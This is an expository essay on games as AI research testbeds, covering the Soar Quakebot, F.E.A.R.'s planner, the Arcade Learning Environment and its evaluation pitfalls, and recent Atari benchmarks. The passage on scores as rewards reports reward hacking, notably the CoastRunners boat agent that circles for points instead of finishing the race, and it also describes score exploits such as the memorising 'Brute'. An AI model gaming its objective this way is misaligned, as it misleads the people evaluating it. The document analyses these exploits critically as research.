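When an operator is too abstract to carry out directly, Soar creates a subproblem and runs the same cycle on it. In one recorded example, the bot chose to collect items, then had to decide which item to get and chose a shotgun in the same room. Getting the shotgun required going to it, which meant turning to face it and then moving. The bot waited several cycles for the turn to finish before it started to move.

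Soar keeps checking its rules at every level of this hierarchy. If an enemy appears while the bot is turning toward the shotgun, a rule can propose attacking, and Soar abandons the whole task. This was one way to combine quick reactions with longer plans, a problem that Kitano and colleagues had raised about soccer.

Laird's group tried to give the bot roughly the information a human player has. It could see only unobstructed objects in front of it and hear only nearby sounds. Walls were difficult because Quake II stores them as polygons and doesn't label which are walls or doorways. The bot therefore measured the distance to the nearest surface in front, behind and on both sides, and built its own map as it explored. To keep this simple, Laird limited the bot to flat levels with rectangular rooms and hallways.

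People wrote all the tactics, such as running away when low on health or waiting in a corner that an enemy cannot see from the door. Before anticipation was added, these tactics consisted of 100 operators and 715 rules.

### How the Quakebot anticipated its opponents

Expert players anticipate what their opponents will do. Dennis Fong, the best-known Quake player of the time, told *Newsweek* about waiting at a doorway and firing a rocket before his opponent came around the corner. A programmer could write such an ambush for one door, but would have to do it again for every door in every level. Laird instead had the bot work out what it would do in the enemy's place.

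Suppose the bot sees an enemy some distance away, heading north toward a small room that contains a heart, which restores health. The enemy is not looking at the bot. The bot then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates an internal copy of the enemy's situation from the enemy's position, health, armor and weapon, and adds its own map of the level.
2. It applies its own tactics to that situation. In the enemy's place, it would fetch the heart, so it predicts that the enemy will enter the hallway and then the small room.
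3. It continues the simulation. With the heart gone, the enemy would wander, and the room has only one exit, so the enemy would return through the hallway to the room where the bot is standing.
4. After each simulated move, it compares distances. The enemy needs four moves to return to this room and the bot is already there. The bot could also reach the hallway first, but there is nowhere to hide in a hallway.
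5. It moves next to the door and waits to shoot the enemy from the side or from behind. If it has a rocket launcher, it fires when it hears the enemy approaching.

If the enemy turns around at any point, the bot stops predicting and attacks. It also stops predicting if the enemy would have several equally good choices, so it would have made no prediction if there had been three doors in the small room.

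Laird needed only 34 new rules to produce and recognize useful predictions, and changed three old ones. Some of the new rules show the frame problem on a small scale. When the simulated enemy picks up a health item, its health rises only because somebody wrote a rule for it.

A long prediction could take a few seconds, by which time the enemy might be gone. Soar can store the result of this reasoning as a new rule, a process called chunking. One learned rule was roughly that if an enemy in room 11 has full health and the weakest gun, and the bot is two rooms away from room 3, the enemy will enter room 3 through door 7. This kind of learning helps the bot reach conclusions that its existing rules already imply more quickly, and it does not use reward.

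The method assumes that the enemy will act as the bot would in the same position. An opponent who prefers other weapons will go to other rooms, and the bot will wait at the wrong door. Laird suggested having the bot learn each opponent's habits, but left that for later work.

### Aim and speed against tactics

Laird (2001) wrote in *Using a Computer Game to Develop Advanced AI* that he wanted a bot that wins by outthinking people, not by outshooting them. In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi (2001) tested which abilities affected how well the bot played by changing one property at a time and having each version play an expert human for three minutes. The numbers below are the bot's kills divided by the expert's, so 1 means an even match.

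| Property | Results |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | 0.5 seconds: 0; 0.25: 0.23; 0.1: 0.63; 0.05: 0.71; about 0.025: 0.93 |
| Aim | Poor: 0; good: 0.56; best: 0.93 |
| Tactics | Fewest: 1.0; medium: 0.88; all: 0.9 |

Decision speed and aim had large effects, but the experiment detected no effect from adding tactics. The best aim and probably the fastest decisions were beyond human ability, so this bot got its kills largely by outshooting its opponent. By comparison, two human players who knew the game averaged 0.37 against the same expert.

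Laird and Duchi called this a pilot study, and the results are noisy. The standard bot scored between 0.6 and 1.2 in four games against the expert, so a difference of 0.1 between sets of tactics is too small to be meaningful. The bot they tested also had 715 rules, exactly the number Laird had counted for the bot without anticipation, so the experiment apparently did not test ambushes based on prediction.

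Eight judges also watched videotapes of the games and rated how human each player seemed, from 1 to 10. A bot that took 0.1 seconds per decision got 6.3, while the fastest bot got 5.0. Superhuman aim lowered the rating too. Bots with more tactics seemed more human, though the judges disagreed a good deal. This gives some support to the idea that knowledge makes a character more convincing, even when it does not help the character win.

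### Why game studios took up little of this

Studios had little computing power or staff time to spare for AI. The Quakebot used up to a tenth of a 400 MHz processor, a fast one at the time, and ran on a separate computer from the game. A home computer also had to draw the graphics, and a game might have dozens of characters. Laird and van Lent estimated that a company could devote at most one person-year of work to a game's AI.

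It was also unclear whether players would notice the difference. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues (2002), in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques*, gave the example of Half-Life, whose enemy marines shout things like "cover me!". The shouts were random and each marine acted on its own, but players often believed they were seeing skillful teamwork. Khoo and colleagues concluded that games need characters that look intelligent, and that simple characters can look intelligent.

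Khoo and colleagues built two bots for Half-Life from parallel behaviors ranked by priority, much like Brooks's robots. One of them used 436 bytes of memory while running, whereas the Quakebot used about 3 megabytes, some 7,000 times as much. The team ran 32 bots on the same machine as the game server. Experienced players generally found the bots' behavior human-like, though the researchers did no formal test and admitted that planning is clumsy in such a system.

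According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, test players of the game Halo thought enemies were more intelligent when the developers had only doubled the enemies' health. The article adds that studios avoid unreliable techniques because players remember the one time a character does something foolish. It also notes that the graphics race continued. In 2006 Laird still thought graphics were reaching their limit, but a new generation of consoles started the next round later that year.

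Game studios adopted some symbolic methods. Video games widely use A* to find paths, according to the AI textbook at artint.info (*6.6 Social Impact*). In F.E.A.R., released in 2005, enemies planned their actions with a method adapted from STRIPS, which Orkin (2006) described in *Three States and a Plan*.

Orkin's studio had only one AI programmer, and the state machines in its previous game had become unmanageable. When the designers wanted overweight policemen to stop for breath during a chase, the programmer had to add a branch to the state machine that every character used for chasing. In F.E.A.R., each character has goals and a list of possible actions with conditions and effects. To kill the player, a soldier has to fire a loaded gun, so if the gun is empty, the planner puts reloading first. Each action has a numeric weight, and A* looks for the sequence with the lowest total. If the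 player holds a door shut, a soldier may try to open it, fail, kick it, fail again and then dive through a window.

Planning caught on in this case because it saved the programmer work. Orkin used tricks where they were enough. For example, the last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements. The game has no mechanism for sending any, but players assume the next enemies they meet are the reinforcements.

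The prediction that games would soon need human-level AI was wrong, at least for the games of the following decade. Laird's group had come to a related conclusion about shooters by 2002, when it described their characters as "essentially computerized punching bags" and switched to a game in which a ghost trapped in a house has to frighten or persuade the people there into helping it escape. The argument for using games as testbeds does not depend on the market, because a game can be useful for research even if its publisher has no use for the results.

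### Games as places to learn

The Quakebot needed the game mainly as a setting in which to display knowledge that people had written. A program that learns by trial and error needs much more from its environment, because it has to practice. For such programs, the case for games rests on four premises:

1. Experience in a game is cheap and safe.
2. Researchers can reset a game and repeat a run.
3. The score supplies a reward.
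4. The tasks are hard enough to challenge people, but simpler than the real world.

If all four hold, a game lets a learning program practice quickly on problems worth solving, and lets researchers measure its progress. Any conclusion about AI outside games also depends on the assumption that what works in games works elsewhere. Critics of game research mostly object to this assumption.

### Cheap, safe and fast experience

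A learner's progress depends on how much experience it gets, and on a robot an hour of experience takes at least an hour. In the first keepaway experiments by Stone and colleagues, the soccer simulator also ran at about real time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) is a platform for experiments on games for the Atari 2600 console. Its emulator can generate up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 in normal play.

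The keepers needed about 25 hours of play to reach their best level. The emulator can produce 25 hours of Atari play, or 5.4 million frames at 60 frames per second, in 15 minutes.

| Environment | Speed compared with normal play | Time for 25 hours of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | 1 | 25 hours, plus repairs and battery changes |
| Soccer simulator, first keepaway runs | About 1 | About 25 hours |
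| Soccer simulator, later runs | 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 hours |
| Atari emulator | Up to 100 | 15 minutes |

This comparison counts only the time needed to generate the experience, but the learner also has to process it. Bellemare and colleagues' agents chose an action every five frames, or 12 times per second of play. To keep up with the emulator at full speed, an agent would have to make 1,200 decisions a second and learn from each one, so for a complicated learner the emulator is no longer the slowest part.

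Even so, the speed made a new kind of study possible. Bellemare and colleagues tried five versions of a learning method on 55 games, with 30 separate runs for each combination. Each run had 5,000 practice games of up to five minutes, for a total of at most about 390 years of play. At full speed, one computer could generate that much in about four years and a hundred computers in two weeks. Michael Bowling, one of the platform's creators, said in Amii's *The Untold Story of the Atari Benchmark* (2024) that a researcher who can get the results of 50 days of experience in a day or a week has time to try many ideas.

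A game character can also die thousands of times without damaging any equipment, whereas a robot that tries random movements may break, as Kohl and Stone's robot dogs did. This difference affects the choice of learning method too. The falls that occur during Q-learning in the cliff-walking exercise might rule the method out for a real robot, but in a game researchers can ignore them and judge only the final policy.

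With video games, researchers have no reason to limit how much practice a method uses. A method that needs a hundred years of play may do well in a game but be useless on a robot that can practice for only a week. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how much experience an agent used along with its score.

### Starting again from the same point

The Atari platform can save the complete state of a game and return to it later, so a program can try an action, see what happens, then go back and try another. Nobody can do this in a robot match, because it would mean putting 22 robots, the ball and the battery levels back exactly as they were.

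Bellemare and colleagues tested two search programs that used the emulator to look ahead before every move. Between them, the programs beat the best learning agents and the simple comparison policies in 49 of 55 games. But they took about 15 seconds to choose each action, and a five-minute game has 3,600 choices, so one game took about 15 hours. They could do this only because the game paused while they calculated, which removed the time pressure that had been one reason for choosing soccer over chess. A learning agent is less affected by this problem because it does most of its calculating during training and can act quickly afterward.

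Even when a run can be repeated, different researchers may not run the same experiment. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers had come to evaluate agents on the Atari platform in very different ways, so two groups could use the same game and still produce scores that were hard to compare. When the opponent is a person, as in the Quakebot study, no two runs are the same.

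### The score as a reward

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to a robot have to invent a reward, and the result depends on their choice. The same was true of the simulated soccer players. In a video game, the designers have already decided what counts as doing well. On the Atari platform, the reward at each step is usually the change in score since the last frame.

Using the score as the reward works well in many games, but it can be a poor guide for a beginner. In Tennis, a player has to learn fairly elaborate behavior before winning a single point, but can avoid losing any by never serving. An agent that wins 5 points and loses 20 has a total reward of −15, while one that refuses to play has 0. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing scored higher than all of their learning agents in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape. The best possible Tennis player would still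 get the highest reward, but an agent learning to play that well would score below 0 at nearly every step along the way.

In other games, the score and the goal differ. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also earn points by hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored higher than human players did on average.

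A high score also doesn't show that an agent has understood the game. In Asterix, holding the joystick in the best single position for the whole game earned 650 points on average, and a person who had never played Atari games earned 620. Bellemare and colleagues compared agents with such trivial policies, which helps researchers avoid mistaking an easy score for skill.

The Quakebot had a similar problem. Laird was interested in tactics and human-like reasoning, but the game counted kills, which depended mostly on speed and aim. Game designers choose scores to entertain players, so a score will match a researcher's purpose only by luck. The usual defense is that the score is at least fixed and public, so a researcher cannot adjust it to favor a particular method.

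### Simpler than the world

The Atari console had 128 bytes of working memory and a joystick with one button, so its games are far simpler than anything a robot encounters. They are still hard to solve by brute force, because 18 possible joystick actions 60 times a second give about 10⁷⁵ ways to play a single second. Bellemare and colleagues thought the games were ideal because they were difficult but researchers could expect to make progress on them soon.

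Critics object to what the simplification leaves out. A game character's feet don't slip unless a programmer makes them slip, and its joints don't wear out. Games may also leave out the problem of perception. Stone and colleagues' keepers lost the ball much sooner once they had narrow and noisy vision. The Quakebot never had to recognize an enemy in an image, because the game supplied the positions of visible players. Brooks had made the same objection to programs that receive their facts ready-made.

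Laird replied in 2001 that researchers who write their own simulators tend to include whatever is easy to simulate, and that commercial games avoid this bias because somebody else made them. Millions of people also find these games absorbing, which suggests that they contain something worth studying. But games can leave out physical problems such as worn joints, which a game company has no more reason than a researcher to simulate. Some bias also remained, because Laird's group wrote the code that determined what the bot could see and hear, and so chose which parts of perception to make easy. An agent that receives only the screen image, as in some of the Atari experiments, has to solve more of the perception problem, though a clean 160 by 210 pixel picture is much easier to interpret than a view from a moving camera.

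### Whether skill carries over

An agent that has learned Space Invaders can't drive a car, and usually can't even play another game. Defenders of game research can concede this because they want a method that can learn many tasks, not the skill itself. The better question is therefore whether the same methods work on other tasks.

Gal Kaminka, who had run the teamwork test at RoboCup-98, and several colleagues built a testbed on the game Unreal Tournament, partly because nobody can change the rules or the aim of the soccer simulator. They noted in *Gamebots* (2001) that this can lead researchers to techniques that are useful only for soccer. A commercial game engine lets researchers change the map, the rules and the task.

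Bellemare and colleagues found direct evidence that tuning a method on a few games can make it look better than it is. They tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. One method, DISCO, tried to detect the objects on the screen and used their positions and speeds as features. It did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the new ones. To reduce this risk, they used many varied games written by other people, but results on Atari games cannot show whether a method works outside Atari.

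The Quakebot's general design, in which Soar breaks abstract operators into simpler ones, had already been used for robots and simulated pilots before Laird's group applied it to Quake II. Most of the knowledge did not carry over, so people had to write the rules for Quake from scratch. Laird also noted that the idea of using one's own tactics to predict an opponent is general, but the rules for copying the enemy's situation and simulating its moves were specific to the game.

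### Researchers who stayed with robots

Laird and van Lent complained that nobody was working on human-level AI, with one prominent exception. Brooks's group at MIT was building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso. Brooks and Laird had the same long-term goal but disagreed about which part of it was difficult. Laird saw sensing and movement as obstacles to studying intelligence, while Brooks thought they were most of the problem, so a game that removed them also removed what Brooks wanted to study.

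Other researchers needed robots because their results had to work on robots. Their best learning results came from tasks they had made small enough to practice on a physical robot, such as walking for Kohl and Stone's robot dogs and dribbling for the Brainstormers' wheeled robot. Practicing on the real robot avoided any doubt about whether the results would carry over from a simulator.

Some researchers combined real robots with simulation. In 2001 Drew Bagnell and Jeff Schneider at Carnegie Mellon recorded data from a helicopter flown by a person and used it to build a simulated model. They then searched for a good policy in the model and tested it on the real helicopter. The dangerous part of learning took place in simulation, and the model reflected how that particular helicopter behaved. But they had to build the model themselves and could use it for only one task, whereas a researcher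 with a commercial game or an emulator could start work immediately.

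## Atari games as a test of general competence

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers, and the Brainstormers' tackling skill was useless outside soccer. A program with general competence does well on many different tasks without people redesigning it for each one. It may learn each task from scratch, so a learning method that masters most of fifty games qualifies.

### Why one task is not enough

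In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explained evaluation overfitting in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* using Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers know the best policy, so a program that simply had it written in would beat every program that learns, without learning anything itself.

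Even honest researchers tailor programs to a simulator without meaning to. They try several step sizes, features and starting values and keep whatever scores best, building what they learn about the task from each trial into the program. Whiteson and colleagues called the result environment overfitting, in which the learning method suits the test environment so closely that it does badly in others it was meant for. Simulators make this worse because researchers can run as many trials as they like.

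They did not object to specialization itself. Someone who only needs to fly helicopters should adapt the method to helicopters. The method is overfitted if it works on one simulated helicopter but fails on others.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy was to test a method on many environments drawn at random from a defined range, such as a helicopter that has to hover in a wind of unknown speed. If the range is public, researchers can still tune their methods to it. Keeping the range secret prevents this but requires a trusted outsider to run the tests. The group thought this arrangement was feasible for a single competition but probably not for comparing methods over many years.

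### General Game Playing

In 2005, researchers at Stanford University started an annual contest for programs that can play any game when given its rules. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) explains that the programs receive the rules, written as statements in logic, only when the match starts. For tic-tac-toe, the statements name the two players, describe the empty board and define the legal moves. For example, a player may mark a blank cell on their turn. Other statements define how each move changes the board, when the game ends, and how many points each outcome earns: 100 for three in a row, 50 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The description takes fewer than 50 lines, while chess takes several hundred.

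A program has some time to study the rules and then typically tens of seconds for each move. The programmers can't prepare a scoring formula as Deep Blue's engineers did, so the earliest programs relied on rules of thumb that seemed to suit most games. One was to keep many moves open for yourself and few for your opponent. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, played practice games during the study period to decide how much weight to give each rule of thumb. In the last game of the 2006 contest, it put great weight on limiting its opponent's moves. The game was a checkers variant with compulsory captures, so the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces. Fluxplayer won that year.

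The biggest improvement came from a method that needs no rule of thumb. *CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009) describes a program that plays many simulated games to the end and averages the results. If one move leads to a win in 60 of 100 simulated games and another in 45, the program prefers the first move and spends more of its remaining simulations on it. CadiaPlayer won the contest with this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and nearly all its rivals adopted the method. In some years, the organizers also matched the winning program against a person. The person won the first match, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, no human has won since.

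The contest tested general competence in a narrow sense. Its programs received a complete and correct description of each game, as A* and STRIPS do, so they never had to perceive anything or find out what their actions did. Genesereth and Björnsson conceded that the technology had not yet found widespread use elsewhere. They also described a much harder contest, in which a program would have only sensors, a way to act, and a meter showing how well it was doing. They thought researchers were unlikely to work on this soon. Their article appeared in June 2013, the same month as the journal version of the Atari paper by Bellemare and colleagues, whose agents received little more than a screen, a joystick and a score.

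### The Reinforcement Learning Competition

Researchers in reinforcement learning held their own contests from 2004 to 2009. In *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*, the announcement for the 2006 event, White named RoboCup among the contests that had helped drive progress and promised a pentathlon alongside the single events. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) write in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* that the organizers redesigned the evaluation that year to reward robust learning methods. Entrants competed on six problems. The problem of controlling a helicopter in an unknown wind also comes from these contests.

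Bellemare and colleagues had two criticisms of existing tests. Agents usually received a short list of prepared facts, such as the positions of objects, so they didn't have to solve the problem of perception themselves. Researchers in the field also designed most of the tasks, which therefore tended to resemble the problems they were already working on. Researchers used Mountain Car repeatedly, for instance.

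| | General Game Playing | Reinforcement Learning Competition | Arcade Learning Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the tasks | The contest's organizers | Mostly researchers in the field | Video game companies |
| What the agent receives | Complete rules in logic | Usually a few prepared facts about the situation | The screen image or the console's memory |
| What it has to work out | Good moves | What its actions do, and a good policy | The same, and also which parts of the image matter |

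### From a master's thesis to a shared platform

The Arcade Learning Environment began as Yavar Naddaf's master's project at the University of Alberta. According to a university project page, one of the main reasons it was hard to develop agents that perform well on many tasks was that there was no agreed measure of general ability. Naddaf (2010) argued in *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* that the Atari console could fill this gap. It had over 900 titles, simple graphics and few possible actions, and free software could emulate it on an ordinary computer.

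Naddaf also had to decide what knowledge a general agent may have. Knowing that the player's character is yellow in one game would not help in others, so Naddaf left it out. Important objects have distinct colors in many games, so the agents could use that assumption. Naddaf noted that building an agent for a single Atari game can be fairly easy, but building one that plays many is difficult. After tuning the agents on four games, Naddaf tested them on 50 others chosen at random.

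Bellemare, Naddaf and two colleagues developed this into a public platform. They set three demands for the tasks in a test of general competence:

- The tasks must be varied enough to support a claim of generality.
- Each task must be interesting enough to represent situations that an agent might face in practice.
- An independent party must have created them, so that the experimenters' preferences do not influence the test.

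Atari games best meet the demand for independence. Researchers had built their own versions of Pong, a simple form of table tennis. Games in these versions lasted 200 to 1,000 steps, and the agent often received only five or six numbers as input. A game of the Atari version can easily last 10,000 steps. Its paddle responds so oddly that fully predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 joystick actions. A researcher would probably not have thought to include this quirk, but real machines have similar ones.

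The games are also varied, and include shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, but they all have the same kind of screen, joystick and score. The requirement that they represent practical situations is the hardest to check. People enjoyed the games, which shows that they are interesting but not that they resemble situations outside games.

On the platform, an agent receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and then receives the change in score and a signal when the game is over. Researchers can give the agent the contents of the console's memory instead of the image. Every game uses the same interface, so an agent written for one game can start on another without changes to its code.

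To choose the test games, Bellemare and colleagues started with the 381 Atari games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept the 123 that had their own article, had a single-player mode, ran on the platform, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes. They then drew 50 of these at random. They tuned their methods on five other games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They wrote that researchers should ideally evaluate an agent on the test games only once and change nothing afterward.

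### Learning from the screen before deep learning

All the learning agents in the 2013 study used Sarsa and estimated Q-values as a weighted sum of features. They differed in how they obtained the features:

- **Basic** divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and asks, for each of 128 colors, whether that color appears in the tile. This gives 28,672 features.
- **BASS** uses only eight colors but adds a feature for every pair, such as "green in this tile and red in that one". By simple counting, this comes to about 1.6 million features.
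- **DISCO**, the object-detecting method, sorts the objects it finds into classes before using their positions and speeds.
- **LSH** compresses the whole screen into a small set of features in such a way that similar screens tend to share them.
- **RAM** uses the 1,024 bits of the console's memory and every pair of bits.

The pairs in BASS address the weakness of weighted sums that also affected the keepaway players. In Asterix, it matters whether the green player is near a red object worth points, and a sum of separate terms for green and red cannot represent that.

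The table shows average scores in two of the tuning games (Asterix and Seaquest) and three of the test games. The simple policies chose moves at random, held the joystick in one position, or mostly held it in one position with some random moves. The human player had never played Atari games.

| Game | Best learning agent | DISCO | Best simple policy | Human beginner | Best search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
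| Asterix | 987 | 755 | 650 | 620 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 422 | 451 | 156 | 5,132 |
| Boxing | 44 | 12 | −1 | −2 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 2,720 | 712 | 6,087 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 70 | 2 | 820 | 22,610 |

In 40 of the 55 games, learning agents did better than the simple policies. This was an achievement for methods that knew nothing about any particular game, but no single method did well everywhere. BASS was generally the best. The RAM method did not beat the methods that used the image, although the memory holds the true state of the game. Evidently a weighted sum could not make full use of that information.

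DISCO's scores in the tuning games alone would have been misleading. It reached 76% of the best learner's score in Asterix and 63% in Seaquest, but only 2% in Zaxxon. Across all the games, it did significantly better than BASS in 5 and significantly worse in 48.

### Search with a perfect model

One of the two search programs that looked ahead in the emulator examined every sequence of actions, up to a limit of 100,000 simulated steps. With 18 actions to choose from, four decisions in a row already allow 18⁴, or 104,976, sequences. At one decision every five frames, four decisions cover a third of a second, which was long enough to dodge a bullet but too short for planning.

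The other program used UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search like the one that helped CadiaPlayer win. It usually did much better than the first because it looked further ahead along promising lines of play. Together, the two programs beat both the learning agents and the simple policies in 49 of 55 games.

Four of the six exceptions were Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where points are rare and an agent has to plan far ahead to earn any. Even a perfect model of the game does not help if none of the simulated sequences reaches a reward.

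The search results showed that much higher scores were possible in most of the games, so the learning agents' low scores were not due to the games themselves.

### Memorized games and sticky actions

Neither the original console nor the first version of the platform had a source of random numbers. A game always started in the same state, and the same joystick actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen.

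Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried and the points they earned. It replays the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Separating tuning games from test games could not have exposed this trick, because the Brute did not depend on anything specific to one game and needed no redesign for a new one. It technically met the definition of general competence on Atari games. Adding more games from the same console would not have exposed the trick either, because it relied on a property that all 55 games shared and that most real problems lack.

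The remedy was a rule called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the platform ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later than that about 6% of the time. A player who watches the screen hardly notices the delays, but an agent that replays a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of making them all exactly on time, and a small early error may spoil everything after it.

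Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and a Sarsa agent with improved hand-designed features for 50 million frames each, with and without the rule.

| Game | Brute, without sticky actions | Brute, with | Sarsa, without | Sarsa, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
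| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest scores in Asterix and Space Invaders, ahead of the deep Q-network. With them, it lost about 95% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while the deep Q-network's scores hardly changed. Sarsa lost almost a fifth of its score in the same two games. Machado and colleagues wanted a rule that would not make the games harder for programs that didn't exploit their predictability, and sticky actions nearly met that aim. Sarsa's losses may mean that delayed actions make these games slightly harder, or that Sarsa had also benefited a little from that predictability.

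"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" considers several alternatives to sticky actions. Waiting for a random number of frames at the start changes only the opening position, so methods like the Brute still work, and in Freeway it has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones can be fatal in Q*bert, where one wrong jump takes the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can release the joystick before landing near the edge and will probably be safe.

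### Whether researchers kept the test games apart

Researchers did not always keep tuning games separate from test games. Machado and colleagues found that some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and others tuned them separately for each game. Tuning for each game is the kind of redesign that the definition of general competence rules out. A high average obtained this way shows only that a method can play many games after an expert has adjusted it to each one.

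The amount of practice also varied. Bellemare and colleagues had trained every agent for 5,000 plays of a game, but good players survive longer in many games, so agents that learned quickly also got more practice. Researchers later switched to counting frames, usually 200 million, which is about 38 days of play. Some reported an agent's best score during training rather than its score at the end, which overstated the performance of methods that reached a high score and then lost the skill. Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 plays at fixed points during training.

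They also recommended going back to separating the games used for tuning from those used for testing, but this gets harder every year with a public collection. The test games can be new to the first group that uses them, but once a paper has reported that Montezuma's Revenge is hard because its rewards are rare, later researchers may design methods with that game in mind, even if they never tune on it. A secret set of test games would avoid this, but somebody would have to keep it secret for as long as people wanted to compare results.

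### Atari games in 2026

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human reference in all 57 games of the standard set, which by the usual measure completed the original challenge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that Agent57 used a meta-controller, a part of the program that adjusts how the agent learns in each game. Under the definition of general competence, a program may adjust to each game if it does so by itself.

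Bellemare and colleagues suggested moving on to newer consoles, such as the Nintendo, once Atari became too easy, but many researchers have kept the old games and made the conditions harder. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) focuses on ten challenging games with 200 million frames each. Options are sequences of actions that an agent treats as one choice, like the macro-actions that Stone's keepers were given in advance.

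Another harder condition is a limit on practice. Atari 100K, a benchmark from 2020, gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Since the games use different scales, researchers convert the results to human-normalized scores, in which 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference:

normalized score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 points and the human reference is 12.1, so an agent that scores 75 has a normalized score of (75 − 0.1) ÷ (12.1 − 0.1) = 6.2. The table applies the formula to five of the 26 games. The raw scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a learning method of that name, and the reference scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). DreamerV3 is another recent method.

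| Game | NASDAQ, raw | NASDAQ, normalized | DreamerV3, raw | DreamerV3, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 75 | 6.2 | 82 | 6.8 |
| Breakout | 17 | 0.53 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Freeway | 13 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Alien | 1,183 | 0.14 | 1,118 | 0.13 |
| Battle Zone | 4,880 | 0.07 | 20,300 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 1.5 | | 1.6 |

Both averages are well above 1 only because of Boxing. In the other four games, each method is far below the human reference. Bellemare and colleagues met the same problem in 2013, when LSH looked far better than its rivals on average entirely because of Zaxxon. Researchers now often report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

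Comparisons with human play also depend on which human is the reference. The beginner in the 2013 study scored 156 in Seaquest, and the best learning agent scored 665, more than four times as much. The professional player behind the reference scores in the table earned about 42,055 in the same game, which would give that agent a human-normalized score of about 0.01. The conditions were not identical, but most of this difference comes from the choice of person. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) distinguishes average-human from best-human references and reserves the word "superhuman" for agents that beat the best.

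In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) tried to improve what an agent learns from two hours of play. They trained five of the large neural networks used in BBF, a strong earlier method, side by side. The agent averages their Q-value estimates, so the errors of individual networks partly cancel out. With five runs per game, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 for BBF to 0.96. A single network of about the same total size reached only 0.72, so the gain did not come from size alone.

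The improved method beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games and needed about eight times as much computing. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran both methods at a setting that uses less computing than the one at which BBF does best, so 0.96 is not a record for the benchmark. They took most of their settings from BBF unchanged and did not tune the number of networks, so the gain is less likely to come from fitting the 26 games. But the games have been public for years, and the benchmark's creators left out those that require advanced exploration or memory. The results therefore show how quickly agents can learn the more approachable games.

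Agents that learn a model of the game have also become common. In 2017, Machado and colleagues knew of no clear success at planning with such a model on the platform. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares its method with six that learn at least part of such a model, including DreamerV3. These agents practice or plan in their own approximation of the game, whereas the search programs of 2013 needed an exact copy.

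### A robot at the joystick

In the emulator, the game pauses while the agent decides. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) at Keen Technologies built a setup in which the game keeps running. A camera watches a small screen, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick. The game runs at 60 frames per second in the Arcade Learning Environment on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, rather than on an original console.

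Showing a frame, capturing it and moving the joystick together take about 165 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time. About ten frames pass before an action takes effect, not counting the time the agent needs to choose it. This brings back the time pressure that made soccer attractive as a successor to chess. Perception remains easier than in soccer, because markers on the screen show the agent where the picture is and what reward it has earned.

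The agents learned six games directly on the robot, with four or five runs per game. Each run took five to six hours, for a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. During development, screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and the robot's jerky movements ruined the joystick until Javed and colleagues made the movements smoother. The finished setup costs less than $1,000 and has run for weeks without a mechanical failure.

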